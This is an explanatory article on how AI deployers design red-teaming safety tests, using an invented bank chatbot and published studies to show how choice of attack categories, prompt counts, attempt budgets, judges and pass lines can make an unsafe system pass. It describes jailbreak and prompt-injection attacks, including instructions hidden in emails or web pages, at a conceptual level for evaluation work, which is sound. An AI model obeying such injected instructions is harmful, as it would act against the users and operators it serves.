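# Selective safety testing when AI deployers choose their own checks

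## How a deployer sets up a safety test and what a pass claims

Organisations often test AI systems before putting them into use by attacking them. Testers send prompts meant to draw out harmful, insecure or forbidden behaviour, and count how often the system produces it. This is usually called red teaming, a term that came to AI from military exercises by way of computer security. Selective safety testing happens when the organisation that needs the pass also decides what the test includes, and its decisions lead to a reported result that overstates how safe the product is. Sometimes this is deliberate, but a tight budget, a tool's default settings or an honest mistake about which attacks matter can have the same effect.

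The organisation in that position is often a *deployer*, which puts an AI system into use for its customers or staff, whether or not it built the underlying model. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. A bank that rents a language model to build a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, and the company it rents from is the developer. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, gives Snap's My AI chatbot and Roblox's feature for building game worlds as examples of such products. Some firms, such as Meta, are both developers and deployers.

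When no rule prescribes the test, deployers can set it up almost however they like. In 2024, Ofcom found no industry-agreed standards for red teaming. Two years later, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### The steps of an automated test

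The manuals for two testing tools, Promptfoo and Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, show what a deployer can change in a safety test and what happens by default, but not how often deployers change the defaults. Promptfoo is an open-source program that tests AI applications by attacking them. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo, it said that over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies used the program. Microsoft's agent does a similar job for systems on Microsoft's cloud.

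The deployer first picks the attack categories, which are the kinds of harmful outcome or misuse that the test will try to provoke, such as leaking personal data. Promptfoo has a separate attack generator, or plugin, for each type of attack, and its *Red Team Plugins* page listed 157 of them in early 2026. Users select the plugins they want or take a ready-made set, and Promptfoo's *Getting started* advises, "if in doubt, stick with 'Default'". Microsoft's defaults are narrower. As of mid-2025, the default scan in its *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* covers four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A bank that ran this default scan would not learn whether its chatbot reveals other people's balances. Microsoft does have a test for leaks of sensitive data, but its *AI Red Teaming Agent* page lists the test only for agents (systems that can act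 through software tools) and only for scans that run in the cloud.

The deployer then decides how many prompts to test, in which language, in what disguise and with which attacking model. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the program by default writes five prompts per plugin, in English, and sends them both plainly and through two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts built to get a model past its own rules. One kind chains several known tricks together, and the other uses the results of earlier attempts to pick attacks that work against the particular target. Microsoft's local scan writes ten prompts per category, forty in all, and sends them only in plain form unless the user adds disguises, such as encoding the text or moving the request into the past tense. Microsoft recommends starting with the plain form, though it calls this "the most naive method" of attack. Promptfoo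 warns that most models produce low-quality attacks when users generate them entirely on their own machines.

The tool sends these prompts to the target system, which should be the whole product: the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and the filters that block inputs or outputs. In practice, the tool attacks whatever address the user supplies. Microsoft's training exercise *Task 01* begins with a stand-in that has no model behind it and returns the same refusal to everything. The learner sends it twenty prompts and confirms that every attack failed before moving on to a real model. In a less artificial case, a Microsoft blog post describes attacks on a chatbot that looks up records before it answers, tested with three different underlying models. The attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5 percent with Hermes 3 3B. But GPT-4o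 mini ran on Microsoft's own hosting, which adds a content filter. The filter caught many of the attacks, so the 0 percent is a result for the model and the filter together.

A judge now decides from each reply whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, and models do the job in over half of the evaluation tools in a survey by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Whoever judges, the deployer can decide what counts as a failure. Promptfoo lets the user write guidance that overrides its own criteria. In one example from its manual, the chatbot may discuss investment funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice. Microsoft's test for prohibited actions uses a list that the user confirms or edits, according to the company's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. Microsoft "discourages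 deselection" of the default items that derive from regulation, but the user can still remove them.

The verdicts determine the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. A lower rate is safer. Tools differ in the denominator they use. Microsoft divides successful attacks by all attacks. An example scan in its manual has four goals, each sent once plainly and four times in disguise, for a total of twenty attacks. If only one disguised attempt succeeded for each goal, the rate would be 20 percent of attacks (4 out of 20) but 100 percent of goals. The two rates are the same when each goal is tried only once.

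Finally, the deployer compares the measured attack success rate with the *pass line*, the highest rate that still counts as a pass. Ofcom advises evaluators to set such a threshold but leaves the number to them. In Promptfoo, the threshold is a number in a script. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives one example that rejects a product when fewer than 95 percent of tests pass and another that rejects it on any failure. Both are for general quality tests, but a deployer could write the same few lines for attack tests.

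### An invented bank chatbot

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A bank deploys a chatbot that answers questions about accounts and can carry out small tasks, such as freezing a card or refunding a fee. The bank has identified eight attack categories. Each has a true one-attempt failure rate, which is the share of attacks that would succeed if someone sent every possible prompt in that category once. No real deployer knows these rates, but the example specifies them so that readers can check test results against them.

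| Attack category | What the attacker wants | True one-attempt failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Abusive text about a person or group | 0.5% |
| Self-harm | Encouragement or instructions | 1% |
| Help with crime | A phishing message in the bank's name | 1% |
| Hidden instructions | The text that tells the chatbot how to behave | 2% |
| False commitments | A promise of an interest rate the bank never offered | 2% |
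| Investment advice | A specific recommendation to buy or sell | 4% |
| Personal data | Another customer's details | 10% |
| Unauthorised actions | A refund or payment beyond the user's rights | 20% |

The bank sets its pass line at 2 percent and weights the categories equally. The eight rates add up to 40.5, so the average is 40.5 / 8, or about 5 percent, and the chatbot should fail by the bank's own standard. Five categories meet the line individually. The three that miss it are the closest to the bank's own business. This pattern is plausible because a developer can train a model against abuse and self-harm in general but cannot know this bank's refund rules. Ofcom makes a related point when it describes developers' testers as second-guessing how their many customers will use a model.

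### Three claims behind one pass

Suppose the bank sends five prompts in each category, which is Promptfoo's default, and tries each prompt once, for a total of forty. A single success would put the rate at 2.5 percent, above the threshold, so the bank passes only if no prompt succeeds. None does, and the bank announces that its chatbot has passed a safety test.

In the narrowest sense, a pass means that when these forty prompts were sent to that system on that day, the judge counted none of the replies as a failure. An honest and complete record is enough to support this claim.

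A customer or regulator probably takes the result more broadly, to mean that prompts of this kind would succeed no more than 2 percent of the time. Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same gap between what was tested and what readers infer. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply statistical models to benchmark results for NIST. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, their work separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across a broader population of similar questions. To support the broader claim, the bank has to define the population of prompts, sample from it without bias, and sample enough of them.

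Forty is not enough. If the prompts are independent random draws from each category, the chance that none of them succeeds is

(0.995 × 0.99² × 0.98² × 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.80)⁵ ≈ 0.11.

A chatbot with a true average of 5 percent would pass about one honest run in nine. A chatbot whose true rate was exactly 2 percent in every category would deserve to pass but would do so in only 45 percent of runs, because 0.98⁴⁰ is about 0.45. To support "at most 2 percent" at the conventional 95 percent confidence level with no successes, the bank would need 149 prompts, the smallest number *n* for which 0.98ⁿ is below 0.05.

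Adding prompts reduces only the error due to chance. If one model wrote all 149 prompts in polite English, the result applies only to polite English prompts written by that model. Promptfoo tells users that languages with little training data, such as Bengali or Swahili, often expose weaknesses in a system that is well defended in English. The judge also introduces error. Microsoft cautions that its scoring relies on generative models, can be "non-deterministic, non-predictive", and always carries some chance of false positives.

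The broadest reading of a pass is that the product is safe. Even a perfect measurement of the second claim would be far from enough to show this. The bank would also have to show that its categories include the harms that matter, that real attackers try no harder than the testers did, and that customers get the same system the testers attacked. It would then need to justify the 2 percent rate, at which 10,000 hostile messages produce about 200 successes. That may be tolerable if the successes only make the chatbot rude, but surely not if they make it send money to the wrong person, and an average over categories does not distinguish between the two.

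In an analogy from CSET, a bank worried about burglars hires people to break into its vault and gives them lockpicks and rope. If the vault stays shut, the bank has learned something about burglars but very little about whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door. In a separate post on the limits of red teaming, CSET (2025) explains that a test can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so the results are a "snapshot" of what happened under specific conditions. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation for an AI agent toolkit's own attack tests, similarly warns users that "a pass on one category says nothing about the others" and that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee".

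### Misleading with and without intent

A deployer can make all of these choices in good faith. Ofcom estimated the work needed for a first red-team exercise at a hypothetical social media service, testing whether its chatbot will produce eating-disorder content. That one kind of harm would take 143 person-days. Ofcom expects repeat exercises to cost less, but first exercises for eight categories would take 1,144 person-days at the same rate. A bank that tests only the few categories it worries about most may be spending its money sensibly. Promptfoo recommends removing plugins that are irrelevant to the product, which is sound advice if the person removing them judges relevance correctly. CSET observes that the scope of a red-team exercise rests on predictions about what a system will do in the world, and that blind spots in testing lead to harms nobody anticipated. The bank's pass misleads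 readers who assume it covers what the bank left out.

Some selective practices have names, mostly from other fields. *Cherry-picking* is choosing tests or results because they look favourable, and *audit shopping* is choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable opinion. Both involve a motive by definition. *P-hacking*, a term from statistics, is trying many analyses or samples and reporting the one that gives the wanted result, which people can do without noticing. A tester p-hacks, for example, by seeing an alarming rate, sincerely deciding that the judge was too strict, loosening the instructions and reporting only the second rate. *Preregistration* means fixing a dated plan of the tests, scoring and pass line before anyone sees a result, so that a reader can at least tell whether the instructions changed.

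## Choosing which attacks to test

The attack success rate of a whole product is a weighted average of the rates in its attack categories. If category *i* gets a share *wᵢ* of the prompts, and attacks in that category succeed at a rate *rᵢ*, the expected overall rate is

*R* = *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *wₖrₖ*,

where the shares add up to 1. Whoever designs the test sets the shares. Leaving a category out sets its share to zero, and this lowers *R* whenever the category is worse than average.

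If the invented bank tests only its five safest categories, with equal numbers of prompts in each, the expected rate is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.3 percent, which is a pass. With all eight categories, the same chatbot's expected rate is 40.5 / 8, or about 5 percent, which is a fail. The bank doesn't need to drop all three of its weak categories to pass. Dropping unauthorised actions lowers the average to 20.5 / 7, or 2.9 percent, and also dropping personal data lowers it to 10.5 / 6, or 1.75 percent, which is a pass even with investment advice included.

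These are long-run averages, and the result of a small test also depends on luck. The bank needed a test with no failures to pass, and it had an 11 percent chance of that with forty prompts spread over all eight categories. Spreading the forty prompts over only the five safest categories would raise the chance to 59 percent.

A real model's failure rate can vary just as much from one category to the next. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces refusal rates from AIR 2024, a public set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2 percent of requests about self-harm, 9 percent of those involving hate, 17 percent involving violence or extremism, and 31 percent for sexual content. The average of the four is 15 percent, but a tester who ran only the first two would report 6 percent. These figures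 only illustrate the spread, because the model is old and a deployed product has instructions and filters that a bare model lacks.

### Uneven numbers of prompts

A deployer can also get a low success rate without leaving out any category. Suppose the bank sends fifty prompts in each of its five safest categories and five in each of the other three. It should expect 3.25 successes from the first group and 1.7 from the second, which is 4.95 out of 265, or 1.9 percent. The bank passes, and it can truthfully say that it tested all eight categories. This could easily happen by accident, because anyone can download thousands of prompts about abuse and self-harm, but somebody at the bank has to write the ones about its refund rules.

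Equal weights would remove this distortion, but they are also a choice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teamers have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across categories, so one category's prompts may be much harder than another's. They suggest that comparing categories makes sense if the prompts in each are a sample of what real users send.

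Yu and colleagues try something similar by multiplying each category's failure rate by how often the topic comes up in WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81 percent) and requests involving violence or extremism (85 percent). But sexual requests were much more common, so the estimated frequency of harmful answers was roughly 1.2 percent of all queries for sexual content, compared with 0.12 percent for violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users.

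Weighting by ordinary traffic would give almost no weight to the category that could cost the bank the most, because very few customers try to steal refunds. Someone who does try will use the category that works, and will succeed 20 percent of the time on a first attempt. No single weighted average can represent both the typical customer and the thief, so the bank should publish the rate for each category, along with the number of prompts behind it.

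### Prompts that are not really attacks

Rates for each category can still mislead if some of the prompts are harmless. Suppose that three out of four prompts in the bank's three weakest categories are harmless questions, such as how long a refund takes. The chatbot answers these properly, so the judge records no failures for them, and the measured rates in those categories fall to a quarter of their true values, from 4, 10 and 20 percent to 1, 2.5 and 5 percent. The average over all eight categories is now 15 / 8, or 1.9 percent, and the bank passes again. The bank has covered every category and weighted them equally, so an outsider could discover the problem only by reading the prompts.

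Published research has included harmless prompts, though in the best-documented case they made the models look less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 prompts in sixteen categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. For the category "political activities", Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and remarked that OpenAI explicitly prohibited such uses.

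Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in this category with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model *could* do something. One, for example, asked whether it could help produce a large number of social media posts for a political campaign. Meta's Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. The one clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

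Sorting the prompts takes judgement, and a stricter reader might move some of the seven borderline prompts into the first group. But a rate above 80 percent in this category seems unlikely to measure how often the models broke the policy. The weak prompts inflated the rate because the study counted answering as a success for the attacker. A judge that looked for actual campaign material would have scored many of the same replies as safe, and the weak prompts would have lowered the rate. A deployer that picks both the prompts and the judge can therefore get a rate that is too high or too low.

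### Where the lists come from

Users of many ready-made tests have to work out for themselves what is missing. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are published sets of test material with a fixed scoring method. They searched preprints and the proceedings of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for benchmark papers with safety-related keywords in the title or abstract. They removed irrelevant papers by hand and classified the rest in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

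Yu and colleagues found that 66 percent of the 210 safety benchmarks in their sample did not explicitly specify the risks they covered, and 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on binary outcome proportions, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. A second member of the team checked each classification, but they advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general.

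Interviews with people who build or reuse such test sets help explain the gaps. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a paper at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had worked with red-teaming datasets. They found candidates through public repositories, ranked them by how widely others used their work, and invited 76. Of those who accepted, twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

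People who reused a dataset generally adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. Some also made their own selections. One interviewee concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he thought them more important than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, because the labels did not match his understanding of a copyright violation. A third used BeaverTails, a dataset that lists more than 100 harmful actions, and found that most entries were rewordings of the same action. Such duplicates give one request extra weight and make the test look bigger than it is. The bank needed 149 clean results to support its claim of "at most 2 percent", but that number is enough only if the prompts are independent. If the 149 prompts are rewordings of ten requests, they may provide little more evidence than ten prompts would.

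Most of these interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence about what deployers do. But it shows that personal judgement shapes the list of attacks even when the person making it has no product that needs to pass the test. A deployer that downloads one of these datasets adopts the same judgements, probably without knowing about them.

Many deployers may not use public test sets much. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The industry participants said their organisations evaluated safety through internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One complained that a benchmark score has no clear consequences except letting a company say its product is okay. Five people are too few to establish what the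 industry does. If they are typical, the gaps in public benchmarks matter less for deployers than the survey suggests, but outsiders have even less chance of seeing what a company's own tests leave out.

### The case for letting deployers choose

Deployers have good reasons to ignore a standard list of attacks. The best evidence comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers of AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms in early 2025. IMDA, the government's digital technology agency, organised it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Each deployer began by defining the risks that mattered most to it, and these depended heavily on what the product was for (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025).

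Changi General Hospital, for example, was testing a system that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for individual patients. If the system gets the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report wrong, the summary may be useless even if the rest is good. Checkmate runs a service that checks whether messages are scams, and it worried that attackers would get the service to label a fraudulent message authentic. Standard Chartered, a bank, had a tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients, and it worried about breaking the rules on investment advice. A scan limited to Microsoft's four default categories would miss all these failures.

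What counts as harmful also varies from place to place. Fourtitude, which builds a customer-service chatbot for companies and public agencies in Malaysia, feared that a model trained overseas would not know local laws and customs on race and religion. A worldwide list of prompts would probably not cover these well.

A longer list can make a weak product look better. Suppose a regulator required the invented bank to add seventeen categories that have little to do with banking, and that attacks in each succeed 0.5 percent of the time. The average over all 25 categories would be (40.5 + 8.5) / 25, or 1.96 percent, and the chatbot would pass without any improvement. Promptfoo's catalogue of 157 attack generators would offer plenty of candidates. In this case, an honest tester would remove the irrelevant categories, which would raise the measured rate.

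Irrelevant tests also use up effort. In the Singapore pilot, many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, and most testers ran a few hundred test cases. Three hundred prompts spread over 25 categories come to twelve per category. If attacks on personal data had a true success rate of 10 percent, there would still be about a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) that all twelve would fail. A deployer that knows which three categories matter could instead run 100 prompts in each, and if every attack in a category failed, that would almost completely rule out a 10 percent success rate there.

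The results of tailored tests are hard to compare. AIDX, the firm that tested Fourtitude's chatbot, found that an attack success rate is difficult to interpret without a baseline. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), AIDX ran the same test cases on the underlying model to see how much the chatbot's added safeguards helped. This comparison does not show whether a competitor's chatbot would have done better.

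### How the pilot's participants chose

The main report describes two ways of narrowing the risks. In structured down-selection, the deployer and tester start from a comprehensive framework of AI risks and rate how important each one is for the product. Standard Chartered and its tester, PwC, worked this way. In the bottom-up approach, they start from what matters to the deployer and the people affected, without looking at regulatory frameworks first. Fourtitude and Changi Airport, both of which had chatbots for the public, used this approach. AI Verify Foundation judged it often faster and more pragmatic, but warned that it "could require follow-up to justify decisions".

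Under either approach, the participants tested only some of the risks they had identified. The report's chart of priorities has a separate count for risks that deployers considered a high priority but did not test during the pilot. One reason was that participants spent so much time deciding what to test and how. The format of the pilot also influenced the choice. In AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025), a case study of a bank's chatbot for its own staff, the tester normally assesses six kinds of risk, including data, security and legal risks. For the pilot, it focused on risks from the model itself and on areas suggested in the pilot, and tested accuracy, robustness and completeness.

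Fourtitude's case study lists three risks that the company prioritised: offending racial, cultural or religious sensitivities, giving inaccurate answers, and being unfriendly or difficult to use. It tested only the first. Fourtitude gave AIDX 68 starting prompts covering 34 topics (eleven racial, ten religious, nine cultural and four on general safety). AIDX then applied ten attack methods to each prompt, producing 680 adversarial test cases. According to the case study, Fourtitude's prompts made the test more relevant and efficient. But because the company under test wrote the prompts, a less scrupulous deployer could use the same arrangement to steer its tester away from problems.

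The pilot offers no evidence on whether anyone did this. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so nobody can check whether the products were weakest on the risks that went untested. The participants were also volunteers with little to gain from a favourable selection. The pilot is good evidence of how deployers choose when they mainly want to learn about their product, but a deployer that must pass to win a contract or satisfy a regulator may choose differently.

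### When tailoring becomes cherry-picking

An honest deployer and a dishonest one can choose the same tests, so distinguishing tailoring from cherry-picking requires knowing how the deployer chose them. The deployer should have a reason for each exclusion based on how the product is used, state that reason before seeing results, and disclose what it left out.

Some reasons for leaving out a test are easy to check. If the invented bank's chatbot had no connection to the payment system, the bank could leave out tests for unauthorised actions, and an auditor could confirm this. "Our customers would never try that" is a much weaker reason, because it is a guess about people who may not be customers. It also helps to check whether the deployer applies its reason consistently. Suppose the bank leaves out personal data because, it says, the model's developer already tests for leaks. The developer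 surely tests for hate and self-harm too, so by the same reasoning the bank should leave those out. If it keeps them, and they are the categories where its chatbot scores best, the stated reason is probably not the real one.

Timing matters because people are good at finding reasons to discount results they have already seen. Once the bank has seen a 20 percent rate for unauthorised actions, its staff may sincerely come to believe that those prompts were unrealistic. Fixing the list of attacks before testing prevents the bank from dropping them for that reason. But if the bank already knows from customer complaints where its chatbot fails, it can leave those categories out from the start, so its reasons for excluding them matter even when it fixes the list early.

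Disclosing which risks went untested protects readers even when the reasons for omitting them are poor. The bank could report a rate of 1.3 percent on five of the eight risks it had identified, and name investment advice, personal data and unauthorised actions as untested. Few people would conclude from that report that the system was safe. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks include a limitations section specifying which types of risk they cover and which they exclude.

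Fourtitude does well by these standards. It gave a reason based on where its chatbot would operate, and the case study lists accuracy and friendliness as priorities that went untested. However, the case study does not date the choice of topics, so readers must trust that it came before the results. Even thorough disclosure can cover only the exclusions a deployer has thought of. Fourtitude's chatbot is meant to answer questions about bills and payments, yet leaking a customer's details is not among the three risks the company prioritised. There may be a good reason, such as the chatbot having no access to customer accounts. If Fourtitude had started from a full framework of risks, as Standard Chartered did, it would probably have had to write that reason down.

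## How hard the system is attacked and how replies are scored

Two deployers can send the same prompts to equally safe products and report very different attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this using measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning vague concepts into numbers. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which the tester must define by specifying the attackers' goals, resources and information, and what counts as success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and both tests measure it accurately, which they call *measurement validity*.

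They wrote about comparing models and comparing attack methods, but a deployer also makes a comparison when it checks its own rate against a pass threshold. Changing the number of attempts per goal changes what the test estimates. Using few prompts makes the estimate noisy, and a poor judge biases it no matter how many prompts are used.

### The attempt budget

The attempt budget is the number of tries a tester gets at each attack goal. It matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

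1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each try has a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of fifty tries works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The table applies this formula to the invented bank's chatbot, assuming that all prompts in a category are equally likely to work.

| Attack category | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
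| Self-harm | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Help with crime | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Hidden instructions | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| False commitments | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| Investment advice | 4% | 11.5% | 33.5% |
| Personal data | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| Unauthorised actions | 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% |
| Average | 5.1% | 13.3% | 31.1% |

Five categories meet the bank's 2 percent line on one attempt, but only one of them still meets it after three attempts, and none does after ten. The bank can therefore choose between rates of 5 percent and 31 percent for the same product. A 2 percent line has no clear meaning until the bank states how many attempts it allows.

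Researchers have compared success rates for attacks that were given very different numbers of tries. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Huang and colleagues reported that their own jailbreak worked on 89 percent of prompts against a version of Meta's Llama 2, while a rival method worked on 31 percent. They generated 392 replies to each prompt with their method and had a scoring model pick the most promising one, but generated only one reply per prompt with the rival method. A prompt that works only one time in a hundred would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

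They also measured how often an attacker could succeed only by retrying. They took the 160 prompts from the jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, sent them unmodified to a small version of Llama 2, and collected fifty replies to each. For 83 percent of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 percent for a single try with the same prompts on the same model. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in their study reached 88 percent, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent.

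These comparisons are rough, because the two teams used different judges. Some prompts were also harmless, which inflates both the 31 and the 83 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to a very high value that a customer of the bank could not select. The experiment shows that retrying can matter as much as ingenuity, but deployers could not apply its figures to their own products.

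The formula exaggerates the effect of retrying when some prompts are much more likely to work than others. The bank's 10 percent rate for personal data rises to 65 percent over ten tries if every prompt works one time in ten. But if one prompt in ten always works and the other nine never do, the rate stays at 10 percent however often the attacker tries. A test with one attempt per prompt cannot distinguish these two cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. The single-try rate stayed near 20 percent across most settings, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more prompts had a small chance of working instead of practically none.

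Anthropic's 2025 system card (the testing report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from the security firm Gray Swan, which had tested *prompt injection*. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close, but 99 percent for a hundred, which is much too high, so some of the goals must have been far harder to reach than others.

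VentureBeat reported these three figures as results for coding, but they come from a general benchmark for AI agents. In Anthropic's separate coding test, attacks on the same model succeeded on 0.7 percent of first attempts and achieved 17.5 percent of goals within 200 attempts. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the rates were 0.3 and 10 percent. A reader who knows how many attempts were allowed can still badly misjudge the risk by attributing the figures to the wrong test.

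Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1's rates were 0.1 percent for one attempt, 0.7 percent for ten and 1.0 percent for fifteen. These are much lower than the 2025 figures, but the attacks were different and the limit was fifteen attempts instead of a hundred, so comparing the two sets does not show how much the models improved. The tenfold rise within the newer set is still large enough that a buyer whose maximum acceptable rate is 0.5 percent would accept Fable 5.1 on the single-attempt figure and reject it on the fifteen-attempt one.

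The same card shows that when an attacker gets many attempts, the success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68 percent. Both figures are correct, and a deployer that wanted to look safe would report the per-attempt rate.

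### The strength of the attacker

A skilled attacker may reveal more in ten attempts than a clumsy one does in 200. Gray Swan also built a stronger version of its coding attacker, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. With the same 40 scenarios and 200 attempts, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93 percent of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

A deployer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have reached opposite conclusions about which resists attacks better, depending on which attacker it used. The weaker attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (9.26 percent of attempts) than against Opus 5 (2.68 percent), while the stronger one succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (56.87 percent, compared with 90.93 percent). All these rates come from tests without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected instructions. Both products can hand risky-looking requests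 to an older model, so the rates describe whole systems rather than single models.

Testers can also weaken an attack by accident. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that mishandling invisible whitespace characters in the attack software could cut the success rate against a Llama 2 model by 28 percent without causing any obvious error. A deployer that made this mistake would see a lower rate and have little reason to look for a bug, though its engineers would probably look for one if the rate were unexpectedly high.

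This doesn't mean deployers should always use the strongest attacker and the largest budget. Anthropic calls the conditions of its coding test deliberately permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they face, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. If the bank locks an account after three hostile messages and the thief has only one account, three attempts may be a reasonable budget.

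For prompt injection, the number of tries depends on how many people the attacker can reach. An email sent to a thousand inboxes, each read by an AI assistant, gives the attacker a thousand tries. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the assistants are treated as independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A lockout rule would not help, because no customer sees more than one attempt.

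Since different attackers have different budgets, a deployer can avoid much of the problem by publishing rates for several of them. Developers do not all do this. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, it found that Anthropic showed how prompt-injection rates rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no such breakdown. Deployers that rely on these documents may therefore have only a single-attempt figure to pass on, or none. (Extra attempts at each goal can only raise the rate. Running the whole test again and reporting the best run has the opposite effect.)

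### The number of prompts

With few prompts, an unsafe system can pass by luck, as the bank's chatbot did with forty. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A system that fails on 2 percent of prompts has about a 67 percent chance of showing no failures in 20 prompts, and about a 13 percent chance in 100.

The bank's figure of 149 prompts came from setting this chance to 5 percent. For a test of any size, solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *r* gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3, and for small rates ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

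*r* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The bank's forty clean prompts therefore support a claim of "at most about 7.5 percent". The evidence for any one category is weaker because it rests on only five clean prompts. That is too few for the approximation, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 45 percent. Attacks on the bank's refund system succeed 20 percent of the time, so five in a row have a one-in-three chance of all failing.

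Developers have also published results of zero successful attacks. In late 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in any of 110 browser scenarios when Fable 5.1 ran with its strongest safeguards. An earlier zero, across 129 browser scenarios, led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, the upper bounds would be 3/110, or 2.7 percent, and 3/129, or 2.3 percent. Neither would support the bank's "at most 2 percent". But Anthropic curated the 110 scenarios, so they were not a random sample, and the attacks in them were first developed against an older model.

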